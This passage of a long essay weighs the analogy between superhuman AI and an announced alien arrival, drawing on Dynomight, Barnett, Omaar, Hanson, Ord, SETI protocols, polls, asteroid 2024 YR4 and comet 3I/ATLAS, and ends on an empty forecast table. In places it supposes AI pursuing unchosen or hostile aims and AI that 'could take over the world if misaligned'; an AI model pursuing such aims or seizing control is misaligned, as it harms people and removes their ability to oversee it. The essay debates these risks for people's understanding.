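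Dynomight reasonably tried to remove every assumption about AI that someone might reject, but this also removed some of what makes people worry about the aliens, as the frontpage reader who saw nothing scary shows. The argument needs readers to accept its assumptions about AI and also to worry about the aliens. Copying was perhaps the wrong thing to remove, since it is hard to dispute that software can be copied. People can dispute how many copies of a very capable system anyone could afford to run, but the story could have left that open.

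### Fewer assumptions, weaker conclusion

Like Dynomight, *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* favors a shorter argument. It criticizes arguments about extinction for often assuming "way, way too much" without making the assumptions explicit. It also warns that the danger that eventually comes may get less scrutiny if it doesn't match the one people described.

An argument that needs fewer claims is also more likely to have only true premises. If an argument needs five claims, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%, compared with 80% for an argument that needs only the first. But the first claim alone supports less, as the table shows, with each row adding an assumption to those above it.

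| Assumption added | What a critic can dispute | What the argument then supports |
|---|---|---|
| AI far cleverer than people may come within decades | Whether anyone can build it | Nobody can be sure that it will be fine |
| Companies can run very many copies | Whether there are enough chips and power | Work on jobs, institutions and the concentration of power |
| The systems may pursue aims their makers did not choose | Whether training leaves them with such aims | Alignment research and tests before release |
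| Those aims will be hostile | Why anyone should expect hostility in particular | Emergency measures, including a halt |

The thirty aliens belong in the first row of the table and the invasion fleet in the last. If a speaker uses the thirty aliens to win agreement and then asks for a halt, they have skipped the two rows in between, and a critic can fairly ask them to address those rows.

A reader on Lemmy challenged Dynomight on this point, arguing that there is always some risk of anything happening, so the useful questions are how big the risk from AI is and over what timescale, what can reduce it and at what cost, and how it compares with other risks, including those that AI might help with. The reader gave the example of nuclear breeder reactors, which could spread nuclear weapons but could also supply a great deal of energy without warming the planet, so knowing that they carry some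 risk isn't enough to decide whether to build them.

Dynomight agreed, replying that the argument is fine as an intellectual exercise but that anyone who uses it to advocate particular policies has to compare risks and rewards as the reader described. Dynomight personally thinks the risk is large enough to justify significant spending, but says the minimal argument "definitely" does not imply this, and is not sure how to spend the money.

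The concession also matters for the alien arrival argument, because step 5 says that preparation should begin, and "it might not be fine" doesn't justify that unless there is something useful to do. One frontpage commenter accepted that aliens and AI with an IQ of 300 pose roughly equal risks, but concluded that people should take neither seriously, since nobody can prepare for beings they know nothing about. The commenter allowed that people could prepare if they had a blueprint of the aliens' biology or could study a related species with an IQ of 50. Another commenter asked what anyone proposed to do beyond the alignment work that companies already have a commercial reason to fund.

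Someone who accepts that the two cases are alike could conclude that neither calls for preparation, but that position is not easy to defend. People who knew nothing about the aliens would not know which weapon to build, but they could still store food, agree on who will speak for Earth and train linguists. Existing AI systems, whatever their limits, can also be studied, unlike the aliens. How much people can learn about a much stronger system by studying a weaker one is a separate and harder question.

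### When a comparison passes for an argument

Another complaint on frontpage was that the alien metaphor is "infected with irrelevant symbolism". The commenter wrote that human culture links alien invasions to mass slaughter, that aliens have some of the qualities of monsters, and that the author was attaching these associations to something unrelated. Someone replied that the aliens might be benign, and asked whether the commenter would stake all of humankind on that "might". The commenter said yes, then gave a different reason for finding the metaphor uninteresting, which was that humans did not create the aliens or bring them to Earth.

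The charge of symbolism is rather unfair to Dynomight's thirty aliens, who bring neither an army nor superior weapons, but it is more accurate about other versions. Hinton and Max Tegmark both turn the visitors into invaders. In Discover's *We Aren't Sure If (Or When) Artificial Intelligence Will Surpass the Human Mind*, Tegmark says that people told of an "alien invasion fleet" due in thirty years would prepare for it. His point is about time, since he thinks that learning to control AI could take at least three decades. He could have made that point equally well with an ordinary visit, without having his listeners picture a war.

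In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Matthew Barnett (2024) makes a general case against such comparisons. He grants that analogies can help explain a concept or give people a mental picture, but he objects that people constantly mistake them for arguments for particular positions on AI risk, often as the speaker intends. He thinks analogies used this way are often misleading and imprecise, because they suggest that the speaker has a specific, credible model of AI when no such model exists.

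Barnett also accuses people who worry about AI of a double standard. They are quick to criticise comparisons that make AI look harmless, such as "it's like a toaster" or "it's like Google Maps". He quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI risk, who objects to the Google Maps comparison because a person thought about what Google Maps should look like and wrote the code, while nobody produces modern AI systems that way. Barnett accepts her criticism but asks whether comparing humanity to chimpanzees is much better, and whether people should be equally strict with their own analogies. He recommends using far fewer analogies rather than looking for better ones.

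*Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, by the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023), raises a related objection. It begins with older descriptions of computing, including a dictionary definition of a computer as a person employed to make calculations and Charles Babbage's 1852 remark that machinery could economise mental as well as bodily labour. These quotations are a useful warning, because someone who thought of the first electronic computers as very fast clerks would have been right about the arithmetic but would not have predicted video calls.

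Barnett's criticism is strong where the comparison introduces claims about AI that nobody has defended, such as those about goals in Grace's first step and hostility in the invasion fleet. The criticism is weaker where the comparison is used only to judge what people should do in an imagined case, and the features of AI are argued separately.

One reply to Barnett is that an analogy should be judged by the point someone uses it to make. *analogy bank for ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that some analogies only establish that a property exists or mark out what has it. For instance, cigarettes can show a naive techno-optimist that some technologies might do more harm than good, even if AI resembles cigarettes in no other respect. Russell's email can similarly provide a counterexample for someone who thinks that a danger thirty years away can always wait.

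Another reply is that the alien image is meant to express how little people know about AI, not to describe what AI is like. On this view, calling a mind alien warns people not to assume that it thinks as they do or wants what they want. This is a fair defence of the version in which strangers send an email, but not of the version with an invasion fleet, because everybody knows what an invasion fleet is for. A critic may also dispute the claim of ignorance, arguing that people know a good deal more about systems they have trained on human writing than they would about visitors from another star.

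The same dispute arose over a story by Yudkowsky. In *that alien message the animation*, an advanced human civilization decodes a message that aliens have written in the brightness of the stars, works out the aliens' physics and technology, and escapes from the aliens' simulation. The humans are in the position of the AI. One commenter agreed that the story was a poor analogy for AI risk but thought it a semi-reasonable intuition pump (a story that prompts a judgement) for why *very* superhuman AI would threaten humanity's existence *if* it were misaligned and nobody had taken other serious precautions. The story shows what great ability might make possible but leaves open whether AI will have it.

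In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that their critics offer no standard argument to respond to and no single text that unifies the AI safety community. Dynomight's post, published a month earlier, is at least short enough to answer, but it isn't an argument for doom. Someone could accept all of it and still think catastrophe is very unlikely.

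In a passage quoted by a commenter on frontpage, Dynomight conjectures that nearly everyone who really believes such a clever AI could arrive has some worry about it, and that nearly everyone without any worry doubts that it could. The discussion there offers some support. For example, one reader dismissed current AI as "a fancy guessing algorithm" and thought that this settled the matter. But there are also exceptions, including a commenter who allowed that AI could be superintelligent but argued that intelligence achieves nothing without status or influence, citing a man famous for his IQ who leads a fairly normal life. These people chose to comment on a blog post, so their comments can show that exceptions exist but not how common they are.

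A randomised experiment would be a much better test. Researchers could show some people the thirty aliens, others the invasion fleet and others a plain statement about AI without aliens, then ask everyone how likely they think superhuman AI is, how worried they are and what they would pay for. If the fleet made people expect AI to be more hostile, Barnett would be right about the effect on listeners. If the thirty aliens made people more willing to pay for preparation without changing their beliefs about AI, the comparison would be working as an argument by parity should.

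## Whether humanity would in fact prepare for aliens

People who use the comparison rarely defend its premise that humanity would prepare for the aliens. Russell predicted pandemonium, Hinton predicted that the world would be terrified and united, and the 2014 article used a rhetorical question, but none of them offered evidence for the premise.

The argument requires only the judgement that people ought to prepare for aliens, not a prediction that they would. Similarly, a doctor can be right to tell a patient to have a lump examined without knowing whether the patient will go.

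The argument would persuade far fewer people without the forecast that humanity would prepare for aliens. That forecast lets a speaker accuse the audience of inconsistency, because they would drop everything for a spaceship yet do nothing about AI. If humanity would ignore the spaceship too, the speaker can only say that people are careless about both. Rosenberg and Hinton explain the calm about AI by its friendly faces and good English, but that explanation is unnecessary if people would be just as calm about an alien fleet.

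No such message has come, so the evidence is indirect: existing plans for contact, some polls, and the response to two objects that astronomers saw coming in 2024 and 2025.

### Who would answer the email

Astronomers already have rules for what to do if they hear from aliens. The International Academy of Astronautics, a body of space specialists, has a committee on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which drew up the first declaration of principles. According to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025), which describes the latest revision, the declaration dates from 1989 and the committee adopted a shorter version in 2010. The committee also drafted rules in 1995 on replying to a signal, and these went to the United Nations committee on outer space in 2000 along with the 1989 declaration. Work on the current version began in 2022 and involved more than 350 researchers, according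 to the International Academy of Astronautics (2026).

Under the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, dated 1 June 2026, researchers who think they have found evidence of extraterrestrial intelligence should first try to confirm it, ideally with other organisations using different instruments. They need not disclose these checks until they have confirmed the discovery, but must then promptly tell the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General. They should publish the data and keep copies in at least two places in different regions. The rules forbid an immediate reply, such as the automatic out-of-office message in Russell's story. Nobody should respond until there have been international consultations, through the UN and other broadly representative bodies, on whether to answer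 and what to say.

The academy addresses the principles to the people and institutions that do the searching, and it has no power to bind governments. It leaves the procedure for the consultations to a separate agreement. The eight principles would cover the discovery of an alien artefact as well as a radio signal, but none deals with defence, quarantine or what to do while a ship is on its way.

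Thirty-seven years after the first declaration, there is a sensible plan for announcing that aliens exist but hardly any plan for their arrival. Governments seldom write plans for events they consider remote, so this does not show that they would fail to act after a real message. But they would have to improvise nearly all of any quick and orderly mobilisation.

### What people tell pollsters

Many Americans believe that aliens have already arrived. YouGov's *Half of Americans believe aliens have visited Earth* reports that 47% of 1,114 adult citizens surveyed from 4 to 9 November 2025 think aliens have definitely or probably visited. In a June 2021 poll of 10,417 adults, 51% thought that UFOs reported by military personnel were likely to be evidence of intelligent alien life, according to Axios' *65% of Americans believe in aliens, new poll finds* (2021). Yet few respondents saw UFOs as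 a major threat to national security, according to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans believe in intelligent life beyond Earth* (2021).

People can tell a pollster that aliens have visited without committing themselves to anything, and the supposed visits have had little apparent effect. An official announcement with a landing date would be different. Still, anyone who predicts pandemonium should explain why so many people believe that aliens have come and yet remain calm.

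Of YouGov's respondents, 29% expected an alien visit to have a negative effect on human civilization, and 14% expected a positive one. Three-quarters thought aliens would probably be far more advanced than humans. While 43% thought aliens were likely to come in peace, the same share thought they were likely to harm or kill people unintentionally. These answers show roughly the doubt about the newcomers' aims that step 2 requires.

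People sound more enthusiastic in other surveys. *SETI and Democracy* (2020) asked how respondents would vote in a planet-wide referendum on replying to a message from extraterrestrials. They favored making contact by 1,127 to 263. In a Talker Research survey reported by Columbia Gorge News, 38% said that confirmation of intelligent alien life would make them curious, while 17% said it would make them fearful.

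The most careful psychological work on reactions to alien life concerns microbes. Kwon, Bercovici and colleagues (2018), in *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?*, asked about 500 people in the United States to imagine that scientists had found microbial life beyond Earth, and to describe how they and humanity as a whole would react. Using software to count emotional words, they found that 5.1% of the words people used to describe their own reactions were positive and 1.3% were negative, compared with 3.8% and 3.0% for humanity's reaction. Another 256 people read a newspaper story about possible fossil microbes in a Martian meteorite, and they also used more positive words than negative ones in their responses.

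These results are little evidence of how people would react to an alien fleet, because they concern the discovery of microbial life rather than an arrival. But people expected humanity to take the news worse than they would themselves, and if they make the same error about intelligent visitors, predictions of mass panic may be too gloomy. Even if Russell's forecast of pandemonium proved right, emptying the supermarkets would not amount to preparation, such as training linguists.

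### An asteroid with a date

The closest real event so far to Russell's email is the discovery of the asteroid 2024 YR4. A telescope in Chile detected it on 27 December 2024, and astronomers soon calculated a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Early estimates put it at 40 to 90 metres across, big enough to devastate a city or a region but not to threaten humanity. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructed the response for NASA from 36 interviews and about 900 emails.

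| Date | Estimated chance of impact | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% | Three centres check one another's results |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | Observatories keep tracking it |
| 29 January | 1.3% | The warning network notifies the UN |
| Early February | 1.9% | Space agencies hold off planning a mission |
| 18 February | 3.1%, the peak | Large telescopes take over as it fades |
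| 20 February | Below 1% | Observations continue |
| 24 February | 0.004% | The agencies give the all-clear |

These are mostly NASA's estimates, and the European Space Agency's peaked slightly lower, at 2.8%. The rise was less ominous than it looked. Early on, the asteroid could have been on any of a wide range of orbits, a few of which met Earth. As ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* explains, new observations ruled out many of the safe orbits, so the dangerous ones made up a growing share of those left. Further observations then ruled out nearly all the dangerous ones too.

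The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which links observatories and space agencies around the world, must issue a warning when the chance of impact from an object more than 10 metres across passes 1%. This warning was its first outside an exercise, and the UN's space office told member states the next day. IAWN said the chance of impact could reach "a couple tens of percent" by the end of the observing season, though it would more probably fall.

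A separate group of space agencies decides whether to recommend a mission. Its guideline is to start planning one when an object larger than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within fifty years. The asteroid probably qualified, but on 5 February the group judged it premature to recommend a mission and decided to look again around the end of April. By then, new observations had ruled out an impact with Earth. The asteroid still had a small chance of hitting the Moon until February 2026, when further observations ruled that out too, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*.

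This episode gives some support to the view that humanity would prepare for aliens. Governments had agreed on the threshold in advance, so nobody had to argue over whether a 1% chance deserved attention. At least 63 telescopes and other instruments contributed observations, even though wildfires had forced the evacuation of the NASA laboratory that calculates the orbits. Waiting was reasonable because a few more weeks of observation were inexpensive and likely to resolve the question.

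But the agencies did little beyond observing the asteroid and telling people about it. They lacked more expensive tools. The radar dish at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, would probably have ruled out an impact early on, according to Lance Benner, a radar specialist whom Borzych interviewed. Brent Barbee's team at NASA calculated that a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could in theory have reached the asteroid in February 2027, but he said that nobody could currently build and launch one that quickly. If the odds of an impact had kept rising, the agencies would have been well informed but would have lacked spacecraft to send. Waiting for more information would also be less useful with aliens, because more telescope time wouldn't reveal what they want.

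### A comet that might have been a ship

In July 2025 the same network of telescopes found 3I/ATLAS, the third object known to have entered the solar system from interstellar space. Within weeks the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb and two colleagues suggested that it might be alien technology, and possibly hostile. In *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?*, Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025) pointed out that its path lay within about five degrees of the plane of Earth's orbit, which they gave a probability of 0.2%. It would also pass unusually close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter, which they gave a probability of 0.005%. When it was closest to the Sun it would be hidden from Earth, so a ship could brake there unobserved. If the object or a probe from it was coming to Earth, they wrote, the best time to arrive was between 21 November and 5 December 2025.

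The three called their paper "largely a pedagogical exercise" and thought a natural object was by far the most likely explanation. Their odds are weaker evidence than they seem, because the three chose which coincidences to count after seeing the orbit, and they could have found different coincidences in a different orbit. They acknowledged that people see patterns in random data and that a sample of three interstellar objects is a poor basis for inference.

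They had also treated the object's lack of visible gas as evidence of technology. Other astronomers soon found gas and a tail, and water ice in the cloud around it. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) concluded in August that the evidence strongly supported a comet. Astronomers still checked for technology. *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS* (2025) used the Allen Telescope Array. The Breakthrough Listen programme used a 100-metre dish in West Virginia and found no credible signal, according to *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (2025).

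The public discussion went less well. According to National Geographic's *We caught a view of an interstellar comet from Mars*, a government shutdown kept NASA from commenting for more than a month, while celebrities and conspiracy theorists speculated about a spaceship. At a press conference in November, NASA's associate administrator said flatly that 3I/ATLAS was a comet. Tangermann's *Professor Rages at NASA's "Deceptive" Press Conference on Mysterious Interstellar Object* reports Loeb's complaint that NASA was repeating an "official mantra". The arrival dates passed without a visitor.

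Nobody mobilised for 3I/ATLAS, and nobody should have, so the episode is no evidence that people would ignore a genuine warning, but it suggests how one might begin. Russell's aliens announce themselves in plain English, whereas real ones might first appear as a faint object with an odd orbit. Experts would disagree about it for months while the public distrusted whatever officials said. In YouGov's poll, 73% thought the government would hide evidence of UFOs if it had any.

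The comet also gave very little notice. Hibberd and colleagues calculated that the best date to launch a spacecraft to intercept it was 9 July 2024, about a year before anyone knew it was there. (They suspected that defensive measures against a hostile craft might prove futile anyway.)

### Tegmark's film

Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2014 article, compared AI to an asteroid in an essay for Time in April 2023. He wrote that if half of all astronomers gave a large inbound asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, you might expect humanity to work urgently to deflect it. He said a recent survey had found that half of AI researchers gave AI at least that chance, but the most influential responses had been "denial, mockery, and resignation".

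Tegmark felt that he was living in *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which scientists have a workable plan for stopping an asteroid but can't compete with celebrity gossip, lobbyists and people who deny that the asteroid exists. He matches replies to worries about AI with excuses people might make for ignoring an asteroid. He pairs "There is no asteroid" with the claim that human-level intelligence can exist only in brains, and "It won't hit us for a long time" with Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars. Another excuse is that talking about the asteroid distracts from more pressing problems. Tegmark replies that those problems won't matter if everyone is dead.

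The film conflicts with the alien arrival argument. Its characters face an obvious physical danger from space, know when it will arrive and have a way to stop it, yet they fail to act. If people would behave this way, the forecast in step 1 is false. Tegmark has also said people would prepare for an invasion fleet due in thirty years. He can hold both views only if he thinks humanity would take aliens more seriously than it takes the asteroid in the film, and he would have to explain why.

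The essay could drop its forecast that humanity would prepare for aliens and still argue that people ought to act on AI. Audiences laugh at *Don't Look Up* because they can see that the characters ought to act on the approaching comet, even though they fail to stop it. But the essay can't consistently use the film and also shame readers by claiming they would respond well to a threat from space.

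The response to the real asteroid, 2024 YR4, suggests when people do act. The film was a satire on climate change, which is expensive to prevent and profitable for some people to ignore. Tracking 2024 YR4 took mostly telescope time, and no industry stood to gain from an impact. Three centres also calculated the probability of impact separately, using measurements that improved with each clear night. Tegmark's 10% is far above the 1% that triggered the asteroid warning, and it refers to extinction instead of one ruined city, but it is a summary of opinions, not a calculation from measurements. No government has agreed in advance how to respond to an estimate of that kind.

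On this account, how people would treat the aliens depends a good deal on whether anyone expected to profit from them. If the aliens seemed to offer new medicines or cheap energy, people who expected to profit would lobby on their behalf well before they landed.

### Whether visitors would unite governments

Hinton's idea that the world would unite has a well-known precedent. President Ronald Reagan told the UN General Assembly on 21 September 1987 that he occasionally thought "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if humanity faced an alien threat. Aides had tried to get him to leave aliens out of his speeches, according to The Fiscal Times' *Ronald Reagan, 1987* (2013). Greenewald's *Ronald Reagan's Own Handwriting Emphasizes Importance of Alien Threat Reference* describes a handwritten note in which Reagan insisted on keeping what he called his "fantasy".

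In the next line, which few people quote, Reagan asks whether an alien force is not already among us, by which he meant war. The passage is reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Ronald Reagan Speech Suggests Aliens Among Us*. His argument is similar in form to the alien arrival argument. Nations would unite against aliens, and war threatens them all as aliens would, so they should unite against war. It also has the same weakness, because he offered no evidence that nations would unite against aliens. By 1987 the nuclear powers had lived for decades with a danger to everyone, and their differences had not vanished.

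Wisian and Traphagan (2020), in *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, argue from the history of international relations that states might fight over a monopoly on communicating with aliens, even if they had only detected a signal. They recommend guarding radio telescopes much as countries guard nuclear power stations. Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, agree that governments might respond this way but doubt that any nation could secure such a monopoly. They add, as ScienceAlert reports, that guarding an observatory could itself cause trouble, because rivals might take the new security as a sign that something world-changing was happening inside.

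Wright and colleagues have a good case about signals, because other countries can usually pick them up with their own telescopes. Their case is weaker for an arrival. A ship can land in only one place at a time, and the visitors might prefer to deal with one government or offer each one different terms. Even a shared threat that has no intentions can strain relations. Centauri Dreams' *What Can SETI Scholars Learn from the Covid-19 Pandemic?* (2020) notes early fears that policy responses to the pandemic, and the accompanying collapse in oil prices, would destabilise already fragile regions.

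The public has no settled view. In YouGov's poll, 28% thought encountering aliens would make the world more united, 22% thought it would make the world more divided, and 20% expected no significant difference. The margin of error was about four points, so the poll only slightly favors Reagan's view that aliens would unite the world.

If governments would quarrel over the aliens, Hinton's forecast is wrong, but the case that they *should* prepare is stronger. Rival governments would take a long time to agree on who will speak for Earth and what none of them may offer the aliens in private, and agreement would be harder to reach once one of them thought it had an advantage.

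## No message has been received: preparing when the arrival is uncertain

In Stuart Russell's story, the aliens email humanity to say that they are coming. Humanity has received no such message about superhuman AI, only forecasts that disagree by decades. A critic can therefore agree that the out-of-office reply is foolish and still see no reason to prepare for AI. Defenders of the argument can't dismiss this difference, since step 2 requires that people can foresee the arrival.

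### The comparison turned round

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, published a full version of this objection in 2023. AI executives and researchers had just signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse Is As Preposterous*, Hodan Omaar replied that they offered no evidence of how AI would cause extinction. She admitted that claims about the future are hard to refute, because something may be "possible, even if not probable", so she applied their reasoning to aliens instead.

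Many astronomers think intelligent aliens might exist, given billions of galaxies that may each contain billions of stars. Omaar also cites Hawking's warning about them. Yet governments haven't stopped exploring space or restricted the development of better spacecraft for fear of meeting hostile aliens, and no world leader gives defence against aliens the same priority as preparing for pandemics. Omaar thinks governments and leaders are right, and that they should treat AI the same way.

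This is a good argument by parity. Russell's email distinguishes one danger from all the other things that might happen. Without the email, humanity would be in its actual position with aliens, who may exist, might come and might be dangerous. Nearly everyone is content to do almost nothing about them. If a bare possibility doesn't justify preparing for aliens, it doesn't justify preparing for AI either.

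Unlike Omaar, whose objection is mainly about whether the danger is coming at all, Andrew Ng objects to the timing. In his remark about overpopulation on Mars, he mocks the idea of working on the problem now. The comparison still leaves open that the problem could come, since people may well settle Mars one day and the settlement may get crowded.

Every kind of preparation is worth less if superhuman AI may never come, whenever the preparation starts, but it keeps most of its value if only the arrival date is uncertain. People who say that superhuman AI could be a century away often act as if they had shown that it won't come.

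Omaar's comparison works only if the two arrivals are about equally likely. Astronomers have found planets around other stars where aliens might live, but no sign that any aliens have set out for Earth. For AI, experts have at least estimated the odds. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts may be wrong, but Omaar would have to argue that separately, because the comparison with aliens doesn't show it.

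She is more convincing about priorities. She mainly objects to ranking AI alongside nuclear war and to slowing its development. The mere possibility of superhuman AI would not justify either, but a modest research programme needs much less justification.

### What waiting costs

A hypothetical example with invented figures shows how an uncertain arrival date can favour starting early. Suppose preparation takes 15 years and is of no use until it is complete. Suppose also that superhuman AI has a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years and a 40% chance of arriving within 25. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if it arrives before people are ready and 5% if they are ready.

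| When AI arrives | Chance | Risk if people start now | Risk if they wait ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 years | 20% | 20% × 10% = 2% | 20% × 10% = 2% |
| From 15 to 25 years | 20% | 20% × 5% = 1% | 20% × 10% = 2% |
| Within 25 years | 40% | 3% | 4% |

Starting now lowers the risk by one percentage point, all of it from the second row. An early start makes no difference if AI arrives within 15 years, when nobody is ready in either case, or after 25 years, when people are ready in both. The gain is therefore the 20% chance that AI arrives between the two completion dates, multiplied by the 5 percentage points by which preparation lowers the risk.

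People could wait ten years at no cost if they knew that nothing would arrive for 25 years, but they don't.

If the chances of arrival are a hundred times smaller, at 0.2% and 0.4%, the risk is 0.03% for starting now and 0.04% for waiting. Starting now is still safer, but only by one in ten thousand. If the catastrophe killed everyone alive, starting now would prevent about 800,000 deaths on average. That seems like ample reason to act, but odds this small are hardly more than guesses, and anyone can invent another danger with the same odds and claim the same budget. This makes Omaar's objection a serious one here, though much less so when the chance of arrival is 40%.

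Some people would also count the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent, which makes even a tiny gain from preparation look enormous. David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such calculations often ignore background risk, the chance that another disaster will end humanity later even if it survives the arrival of AI. Accounting for that risk lowers the value of the distant future that preparation might secure, but makes little difference to how much preparation benefits the people alive when AI arrives.

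The example also assumes that early work is useful. Suppose the first ten years of work turn out to be useless because people misjudged what superhuman AI would be like. Useful preparation then begins in year ten whether or not they start early, so the risk is 4% either way, and starting early wastes ten years of effort. If there is one chance in ten that the early work is useful, the expected gain from starting early falls from one percentage point to a tenth of a point.

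Early work could also make AI arrive sooner. If it raised the chance of arrival to 30% within 15 years and 50% within 25, the risk from starting now would be 3% + 1% = 4%, so starting early would have no benefit.

### When early work is worth doing

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), took seriously the danger that work would prove useless, a problem he called nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another danger mattered more, that regulation would have been a better use of the time, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

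He still thought some work was more valuable when done early, such as working out which problems matter, training people, and raising money or political support. He thought an hour spent persuading others to join could yield a hundred hours of work later. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem for these resources, since people can move money and trained staff to whatever problem turns out to matter. He made an exception for some early technical research, which can show whether a risk is credible and help make a new field respectable.

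Some research also has to be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding staff can't speed it up. Ord was least sure of this point. The business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, far short of the 15 in the example above.

When Ord wrote, a survey of experts had put a 50% chance on roughly human-level AI by 2040. He recommended spending about a decade building up people and resources, then doing more specific research in the decades after. On that schedule, the first period ended around 2024, so the paper is no longer a reason to put off technical work.

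*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues for preparing for an early arrival even when a late one is more likely. If nobody knows how hard a problem is to within a factor of a hundred or a thousand, each doubling of the total work adds roughly the same amount to the chance of solving it. The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of the total work *x*, and an extra unit of work adds less as *x* grows, in proportion to 1/*x*. If AI comes soon, *x* will be small because people will have had little time to work on the problem, so each year of work will have counted for a lot. People working now are also the only ones who can help with an early arrival, whereas later generations can help with a late one.

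Cotton-Barratt compared the value of work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with that of work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. His first model multiplies three ratios, each the median of his colleagues' estimates. They estimated that the early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, and that work on it would be 1.5 times as well targeted because people see near problems more clearly. They also expected the late arrival to eventually receive ten times as much work, so each unit of work on the early one would count ten times as much. The product, 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, makes work on the early arrival about three times as valuable.

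In his second model, work done today attracts more work tomorrow, and the total grows exponentially until AI arrives. The relative value of work on each problem then depends only on the odds and how much work each has already received. The late problem had received three times as much work as the early one, so the value of early-arrival work relative to late-arrival work was 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Work for the late arrival was therefore about 1.5 times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

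These results are fragile. They depend on five to eight estimates of each ratio, all from researchers at one Oxford institute. The first model gives about 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every ratio and about 150 with the highest. The models still show that a low probability alone is no reason to ignore an early arrival, which is enough to support the reply to Ng.

The 0.22 looks like the most outdated number. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt could still write that almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to come after 2035 than before it. If the two were equally likely and everything else were the same, the first model would give 15 and the second 3, so both would favour preparing for the early arrival. Many more people now work on the problem, but other changes since 2015 would have to be large to cancel the effect of equal odds.

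Cotton-Barratt also noticed that someone who prepares for an arrival with a 1% chance will look foolish afterwards 99 times in 100, which makes it hard to ask anyone to spend twenty years preparing.

### Nuclear weapons in the year 1500

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that early work on AI is worth much. He reviewed Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* on Overcoming Bias. The review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, quotes Russell's timeline of "say eighty years", which Russell called considerably more conservative than a typical AI researcher's. Russell believed there was some time left because several major breakthroughs were still needed, though he also called the date inherently unpredictable.

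Hanson replies that Russell is asking for much more than a couple of bright people. The whole field would have to switch from machines that pursue fixed objectives to ones that learn what people want. Hanson thinks this change would be enormous and expensive, and that Russell had not made nearly a strong enough case for it.

He also rejects Russell's comparison with an asteroid due in 2069. In his view, the warning about AI is more like being told that some sort of "thing" will "interact" with people at some future time, and that they will know a lot more about it a decade beforehand, or like being warned about nuclear weapons in the year 1500. Future AI might consist of many small services, none able to do much harm, and engineers have usually waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to stop it failing. For such cases, Hanson advises collecting general resources and waiting.

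This is close to Ord's advice from 2014, which also recommends building up resources that people can use for anything and casts doubt on the value of specific early research. The two differ on how much to do in the meantime and on whether anyone will know when to stop waiting.

Hanson was right that nobody in 1500 could have done much about nuclear weapons. But the comparison fits AI less well than it did when he wrote in 2020, because people can now study and test systems that do some of what worried Russell. A closer parallel may be 1939, when physicists had just learned that uranium atoms could split. They could describe the danger and start work on it six years before the first bomb.

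Hanson's plan also depends on recognising the last decade when it begins. In *Broad Timelines* (19 March 2026), Ord argues that people probably won't resolve their uncertainty about AI until events are already happening, when only the bluntest responses will be left. Nobody has an instrument that will settle the question in a few weeks, as telescopes did for the astronomers tracking 2024 YR4. Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that there will be no fire alarm.

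Ord compares the official who picks the most convenient credible date to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor isn't entitled to plan on the volcano staying quiet just because the experts find that credible too.

### Where the forecasts stand

Forecasters who seem to disagree about dates often have different events in mind. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder. This milestone is reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) turned to two more demanding milestones. A company with the first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, would rather rely on it alone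 than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to superhuman AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of the human. Ord forecasts transformative AI, which he defines loosely as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Sentinel, a team of forecasters, requires AI to be much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The two main questions on the forecasting website Metaculus depend on whether a single system passes a fixed list of tests, which it could do without being superhuman.

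| Forecaster, 2026 | Event | Forecast | Assumes no deliberate slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
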